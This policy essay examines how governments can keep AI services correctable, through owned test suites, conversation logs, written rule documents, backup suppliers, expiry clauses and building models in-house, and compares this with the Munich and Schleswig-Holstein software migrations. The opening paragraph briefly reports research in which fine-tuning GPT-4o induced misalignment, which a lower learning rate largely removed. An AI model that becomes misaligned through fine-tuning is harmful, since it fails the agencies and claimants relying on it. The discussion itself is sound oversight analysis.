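Retraining makes most sense when instructions cannot give a model what it lacks, such as the regional languages that Singapore's engineers added to SEA-LION. An agency that retrains can reduce the side effects by mixing in ordinary data and stopping early. Stopping early may not be possible on commercial services that do not let customers save intermediate versions. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the new skill. The agency would still have to test the model on subjects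 that were not in its training data, and repeat the work when the developer retires that version of the model.

If Bhatia and colleagues are right that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's stances, then most of a closed model's stances are already set when a public body buys it. The buyer generally has to ask the developer for changes, as Estonia did over safety rules for teenagers. With an open-weight model, a public body could start from a version that has had no post-training and do the fine-tuning itself. It would then have to choose thousands of example answers, and a ready-made set such as Alpaca would bring its own leanings on immigration.

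## Measures that keep correction possible

By the time a public body discovers a bad default, fixing it may take more money and effort than decision-makers think it is worth. How much it takes depends largely on what they did before anyone knew of the fault.

### The price of waiting

Suppose an agency builds a service on an AI model. It begins with 20 workflows, such as sorting claims or drafting refusal letters, and adds 30 a year. It later finds that the model discourages people from appealing, and that only a different model will fix this. The switch costs $400,000 for contracts, security checks and installation, plus $15,000 to adapt and check each workflow.

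After one year the agency has 50 workflows, so the correction costs $1.15 million. After four years it has 140, and the correction costs $2.5 million.

Suppose the agency had written automatic tests for every workflow and kept them up to date, for $1,000 per workflow per year. Staff could then check each workflow much faster, and the switch would cost only $4,000 per workflow.

| End of year | Workflows | Correction without tests | Correction with tests | Upkeep of tests so far |
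|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $1.15 million | $0.60 million | $0.05 million |
| 2 | 80 | $1.60 million | $0.72 million | $0.13 million |
| 3 | 110 | $2.05 million | $0.84 million | $0.24 million |
| 4 | 140 | $2.50 million | $0.96 million | $0.38 million |

If decision-makers value the correction at $1.5 million, it is worth paying for only until late in the second year if the agency has no tests. With tests, it is still worth paying for after four years, even counting the upkeep the agency has already paid.

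However, the tests are not clearly worth the money. They cost $380,000 and make possible a correction in year four that is worth $540,000 more than it costs. If that correction were their only benefit, they would pay for themselves only if the fault were more than 70% likely.

In practice the agency will need the tests more often. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main developers replace or withdraw their models within months to about a year. An agency therefore has to change models regularly even if it never finds a fault. With the tests, a full switch after two years costs $880,000 less, a saving of nearly seven times the upkeep to that point. The agency would use the same tests for a minor upgrade, though they would save less.

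### Tests that the buyer owns

Tests can also reveal the fault. A city can write its own, as Amsterdam has done for models that answer in Dutch. A supplier's tests are a poor substitute, because they measure what the supplier considers important and the buyer may lose them when it leaves that supplier.

The US budget office tells agencies to test AI on data that resemble real cases and are hidden from the vendor, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and found that good intentions often failed at the contract stage. FEMA, the disaster agency, bought a planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

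FEMA also used a model that assessed disaster damage from aerial images. Staff noticed that it had trouble telling types of dwellings apart and told the vendor, but they kept no record of the problem. FEMA then extended the arrangement for a year, so another team could have relied on the model without knowing about the weakness. FEMA has since retired both tools. None of the four agencies required staff to record what they learned from buying AI, though all four agreed to start.

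Expertise probably costs more than computing. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs who were buying AI to help assess benefit claims told the Government Accountability Office that they struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts. An agency with that shortage will also struggle to write good tests.

State governments seem to be no better prepared. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classifies 77% of their provisions as boilerplate and 2.4% as concerning fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more. States also let other states and cities buy through contracts they have already negotiated, which saves work, but any gap in testing carries over to every government that joins.

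An agency could have outsiders, such as welfare advisers, rewrite a tenth of the ideal answers in its test set each year to keep the set from preserving old value choices. If their versions differ sharply from the official ones, the agency has probably found a value choice that nobody had discussed.

### Records of past answers

The kidney remedy depended on laboratory results that were often years old. To offer a similar remedy, an agency would have to keep its AI service's conversations and the model and prompt versions used in them.

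Storing all this is cheap. Ten million conversations of 20 kilobytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The main problem is privacy. People tell a benefits chatbot about their illnesses, debts and family quarrels, and a thief or a less scrupulous government could exploit the archive.

As a compromise, the service could store conversations without names and give each user a reference number. When the agency discovers a fault, it can announce the dates and subjects affected, and anyone who kept their number can ask for a review. Many people will have lost their number, and some will have typed their names into their questions, so this gives only partial privacy and a remedy for only some of those affected.

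The agency also has to decide how long to keep the records. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A disability benefit appeal in England takes about eight months. An agency with similar delays that kept its logs for only six months could delete the evidence before a tribunal heard the case.

Contract terms also affect whether correction remains possible. FEMA could not share its damage model's results with state partners because it had not obtained the rights to do so when it awarded the contract. Under the GSA clause, an agency also has to stop its supplier from deleting the data when the contract ends.

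### Value choices in a document of their own

The value choices in an AI service are usually scattered among technical instructions in the system prompt, the filters and the test sets. An agency could collect them in a separate document that gives each rule a number, a reason, a date and a responsible official. The entry on benefit appeals might read: "State the deadline. Warn people who already have an award that they could lose it. Give the success rate at hearings and explain whom it covers. Do not recommend for or against." Engineers would then write the prompt from the document, and each rule would have its own tests.

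If an agency keeps its rules in a document separate from the prompt, a rule can stay the same even when a new model needs a differently worded prompt. If the rule turns out to be a mistake, the agency can use the document's history to find when it applied and which conversations to review. The agency could also publish the rules while keeping the prompt private for security. A rule about appeal deadlines would be of little use to attackers, and a welfare charity could read it and object.

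The evidence for this measure is indirect. GAO reports that the Pentagon first funded Maven, its programme for finding targets in images, without documented requirements because it wanted results quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their promises, and are now writing performance requirements into new contracts. A written rule also needs someone responsible for revising it, and the poverty line had no one in that role.

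The document could also be wrong about the service, because the model may not follow a rule it lists. A reader who trusts the document would then be worse informed than someone who had tried the chatbot. Officials may also resist writing the rules down, because a minister who hopes for fewer appeals would rather not state that aim in a signed document.

### A second supplier and a rehearsed exit

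The State Department was able to replace Claude within days because its chatbot already worked with several models. A backup model is much less useful if nobody has tried it recently. An agency could run a tenth of its workflows on the backup for one week a year, note what breaks and fix it.

Keeping alternatives open is easiest before a system depends on one product. Maven's officials gave several AI vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones. The US Army rejected a proposal to license AI targeting software for a new combat vehicle and is looking for cheaper terms. The software would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. Refusing would have been harder if the vehicles had already needed the software to work.

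Using a second supplier requires a second contract and security review. It also encourages the agency to use only the features that both models share. The second supplier's model may not have different values, since leading developers agree on many restrictions.

Laws can make it easier and cheaper for an agency to change providers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch. The old provider can require at most two months' notice. It must then complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch. The customer can take the data it supplied or generated, but not the provider's trade secrets. An agency could therefore probably take its prompts and conversation logs, but perhaps not a model that the provider had fine-tuned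 for it.

It is too early to know whether more customers will leave under these rules. In the 140-workflow example, the rules would reduce part of the $400,000 but very little of the $15,000 per workflow, because the agency would still have to adapt and check its own work.

### Munich goes back, Schleswig-Holstein leaves

Governments have much more experience of leaving suppliers of office software than suppliers of AI. In 2003 the city of Munich began to replace Windows with LiMux, its own version of the free operating system Linux, to become less dependent on Microsoft. Silicon UK's *Munich Approves €49.3m Windows 10 Migration Plan* reports that the rollout took nearly ten years and reached about 14,800 of the city's 29,000 users, and that the mayor said in 2012 it had saved more than €4 million on licences.

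In November 2017, Munich's council voted to return to Windows. Switching about 29,000 computers would cost €49.3 million, or €1,700 each, and take until the end of 2022 or early 2023, as Heath (2017) reports in *Windows 10 switchover will cost Linux champion Munich €50m*.

People in Munich disagreed about the reasons for leaving Linux. In The Register's *Munich council* (2017), Anne Hübner, a Social Democrat councillor, said that users were unhappy and that about half of the 800 or so programs the city needed did not run on Linux. Kristina Frank, a conservative councillor, said the city struggled to exchange information with other authorities. But consultants from Accenture, a Microsoft partner, had found that the most important problems were organisational, and the city's own IT chief saw no compelling technical reason to go back. The governing coalition had also changed since 2003 and now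 included a party that had long opposed LiMux.

Munich left a dominant supplier and decided to return within 15 years, so it was hardly locked in to either system. But increasing returns were much of the reason it went back, since software firms wrote for Windows because other authorities used it. Returning also had switching costs, because staff had built tens of thousands of document templates with the city's own software, which did not work with Microsoft Office. Munich had avoided dependence on Microsoft by becoming dependent on its own software, so the council approved only a trial of Office, with 6,000 copies.

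The state of Schleswig-Holstein is now attempting a larger departure. Its plan covers 60,000 computers, according to *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*, Niemeyer's (2026) interview with Dirk Schrödter, the minister in charge. In *Open Innovation and Open Source in Schleswig-Holstein*, Schrödter gives four reasons for leaving: limited power to shape the state's own systems, limited transparency, security risks and monopoly prices.

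The state parliament chose open-source software and a policy of using several vendors in 2020, according to slides published by DIHK, the German chambers of commerce. The state also made an open file format its standard and is adapting its specialist programs, the kind that had caused trouble in Munich. It switched its office software early, then its e-mail in October 2025. By September 2026, more than 200 employees of the state chancellery had moved from Windows to Linux, heise online (2026) reports.

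*Goodbye, Microsoft* (heise online) reports that the ministry expects to save more than €15 million a year in licences, and that the conversion costs much less than that. The expected saving is about €250 a year for each of the 60,000 computers. This figure comes from the ministry that runs the project, and it doesn't include the time staff lose while they learn new programs. *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (ntv, 2026) reports a study in which 49% of state employees rated the change positively and about half were neutral or unhappy.

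Neighbouring states may help this time. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern plans a similar change for more than 50,000 employees and is working with a neighbouring state, according to taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026). Each state that leaves Microsoft makes leaving a little easier for the next, so the alternative can also benefit from increasing returns.

Other governments have found it too hard to leave Microsoft. Denmark announced in 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office, but gave up in October 2026. WinFuture's *Kein Umstieg* (2026) reports that 38 ministry employees tried the open-source program Collabora, which showed some existing Office documents as blank pages. The government ended the project without comparing how well the two programs worked otherwise. Swiss administrations that want to leave Microsoft 365 should expect high costs, a need for extra staff and the loss of some functions,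 according to a study by the country's digital administration body, summarised in Netzwoche's *So aufwändig wird die Microsoft-365-Ablösung für Schweizer Verwaltungen* (2026).

In Munich and Denmark, old documents and specialist programs caused more trouble than the new software. An agency that uses AI should therefore keep its prompts, tests and logs in formats that any supplier's system can read. A rehearsal is also valuable, because in Denmark 38 people found a serious obstacle before the whole administration had moved.

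### Expiry dates and compulsory review

Schrödter (2024) set the end of Microsoft's support for Office 2016, in autumn 2025, as the fixed date for Schleswig-Holstein to move 30,000 workplaces to new office software. Because support was ending, the state could not carry on as before and had to make a decision.

An expiry clause deliberately sets an end date for the use of a system. *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper by Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes such a clause for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Public bodies would also need new authorisation before using a system for a new purpose.

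Older expiry clauses have a mixed record. In 1976 Colorado passed a law under which state agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them, and about three dozen states had similar laws within a few years. Roughly a third later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews were laborious and closed few agencies. Texas kept its law and assigned the reviews to a permanent commission with its own staff. Those reviews have led the state to abolish dozens of agencies and change many more.

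Congress attached an expiry date to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. When the date came, Congress added some safeguards and made 14 of the powers permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020. The deadline led Congress to debate the powers but did not make it give up those the government had come to rely on.

An expiry date seems to work best when someone has enough staff to review the arrangement and can credibly recommend ending it. For AI, an independent reviewer could look at the agency's test results and complaints before each renewal. If approval lapsed, human staff should take over the work again, because claimants would otherwise lose the service.

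The Federation of American Scientists reports that some AI reaches agencies when they renew older technology contracts to which vendors have added AI features. Many governments now renew these contracts without examining the new features.

Thorough reviews take a lot of staff time. An agency that reviewed 100 uses of AI a year, at ten working days each, would need four or five full-time reviewers. If it has only one, the reviews will become form-filling, and it would do better to reserve them for uses that affect people's rights or income. Reviews on fixed dates also miss faults that appear between them, so Lu and colleagues suggest triggers for an earlier review, such as a change in the vendor's prices or policies.

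### Running or building a model

A government gains the most control over a model's values if it trains the model itself. Lu and colleagues, some of whom helped to build Singapore's SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus, compare the possible routes:

| Route | Who sets the model's values | What the government mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per use | The developer | Fees that grow with use |
| Private copy of a commercial model | The developer, but the version stays the same | A licence and hosting |
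| Commercial base model with the government's own post-training | Both | A licence, data and specialists |
| Adapted open-weight model | The government, on top of what it inherits | Computers, data and specialists |
| Model built from nothing | The government | All of these on a far larger scale |

The last two rows differ about eightyfold in computing. Apertus and one version of SEA-LION each have 70 billion parameters, but the Swiss team trained Apertus from scratch in about six million hours of processor time, while Singapore adapted an American model in about 76,000 hours. At $2 an hour, the rate implied by the published costs of another open model, the computing would cost about $12 million for Apertus and $150,000 for SEA-LION. Both figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and trial runs can multiply the computing bill by up to four.

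Lu and colleagues had reason to favour building new models, but they advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt an existing open model. They also warn that a government that never trains a model builds up "capability debt", which makes it harder to start later. Small projects, such as a trial model or a national test set, cost much less than building a full model and help preserve the ability to build one later.

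Lu and colleagues use a New York City chatbot as a warning. It gave unreliable legal advice and was shut down after costing more than $600,000. They describe it as internally developed, but it ran on Microsoft's AI services, so the case supports testing systems more than it counts against building them in-house.

A government can also run an open model without training one. For *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) worked with Portugal's state digital agency to compare such a system with the government's commercial chatbot, which covers more than 2,300 public services. Their system ran on local computers and used Gervásio 70B, a Portuguese adaptation of Meta's Llama. It searched government web pages for each answer. Another model then scored how closely the answers matched text from those pages, from 0 to 5.

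| Type of question | Local system | Commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Longer, with background | 3.97 | 4.01 |

The two systems scored almost the same. However, the scoring model was the version of Llama on which Gervásio is based, and it may have given higher scores to answers like its own. The local system also rejected 6% of valid questions as off-topic. When 100 people used it at once, some waited about 30 seconds for a short answer, and with 500 users some waited about 90 seconds. It ran on ten powerful graphics processors, and Branco and colleagues call it affordable without giving a price.

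Their experiment is good evidence that an open model can handle ordinary questions about public services, but weaker evidence about values. As with SEA-LION, a government that used the model would inherit many choices from the base model's developer, in this case Meta. The scores also compared each answer with the government's own pages, so any system that repeated a page discouraging appeals would have earned full marks.

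Even a government that only buys AI needs people who understand it. Mullins (2026), in *From Customer to Hostage*, argues that decades of outsourcing have left US agencies with too few such people. In 2004 the Air Force hired two companies to replace its logistics software, then cancelled the project eight years later after spending a billion dollars. A review that Mullins quotes found that the people in charge "had insufficient expertise in what they were buying". Staff who understand AI could also write the tests, judge a supplier's claims and run the yearly rehearsal, so hiring them may be the most useful expense.

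### Rules that should be hard to change

All these measures take money from something else. In the example, the tests cost $380,000 over four years, which might have paid for one more human adviser. A claimant who needs help today could reasonably prefer the adviser. An agency that uses AI to sort its post may be sensible to buy the cheapest product and accept that switching away from it would be a nuisance.

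Backup systems can also be worse than the systems they back up. WinFuture reports that the European Commission introduced a European messaging program as a backup for Microsoft Teams, and that Commission staff are extremely unhappy with it. If an agency chose its main model for how easily it could switch to another, rather than for how well the model answered, its users would get worse answers every day.

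Another objection is that making rules easy to correct can put claimants' rights at risk. If an agency can correct a chatbot's rule about appeals in an afternoon, a minister can weaken it just as quickly, perhaps in the week before an unpopular cut to benefits. A legislature would have had to debate the same change in public. Frequent changes also treat people unequally, since two claimants with identical cases would get different advice depending on when they asked.

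Some rules should be slow to change, such as a claimant's right to be told that they can appeal, to reach a human official and to get the same treatment as others in their position. A legislature could put these rules in a statute and require every new model to pass tests for them before it goes into service. The agency could add to those tests but not remove any. It would then use the same tools to make its systems easier to correct and to prevent these rules from being changed quietly.

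Legislators can entrench mistakes too. If Congress had written the kidney formula into law in 1999, when many specialists thought the race adjustment made it more accurate, the transplant network's board could not have voted to ban the adjustment. A statute is safer if it sets out what people are entitled to and leaves the method open. It might require that every refused claimant be told of the right to appeal and the deadline, without fixing the wording or the model. Elected governments may reasonably differ on whether the chatbot should also encourage people to appeal, so any rule on that belongs in the document the agency can revise.
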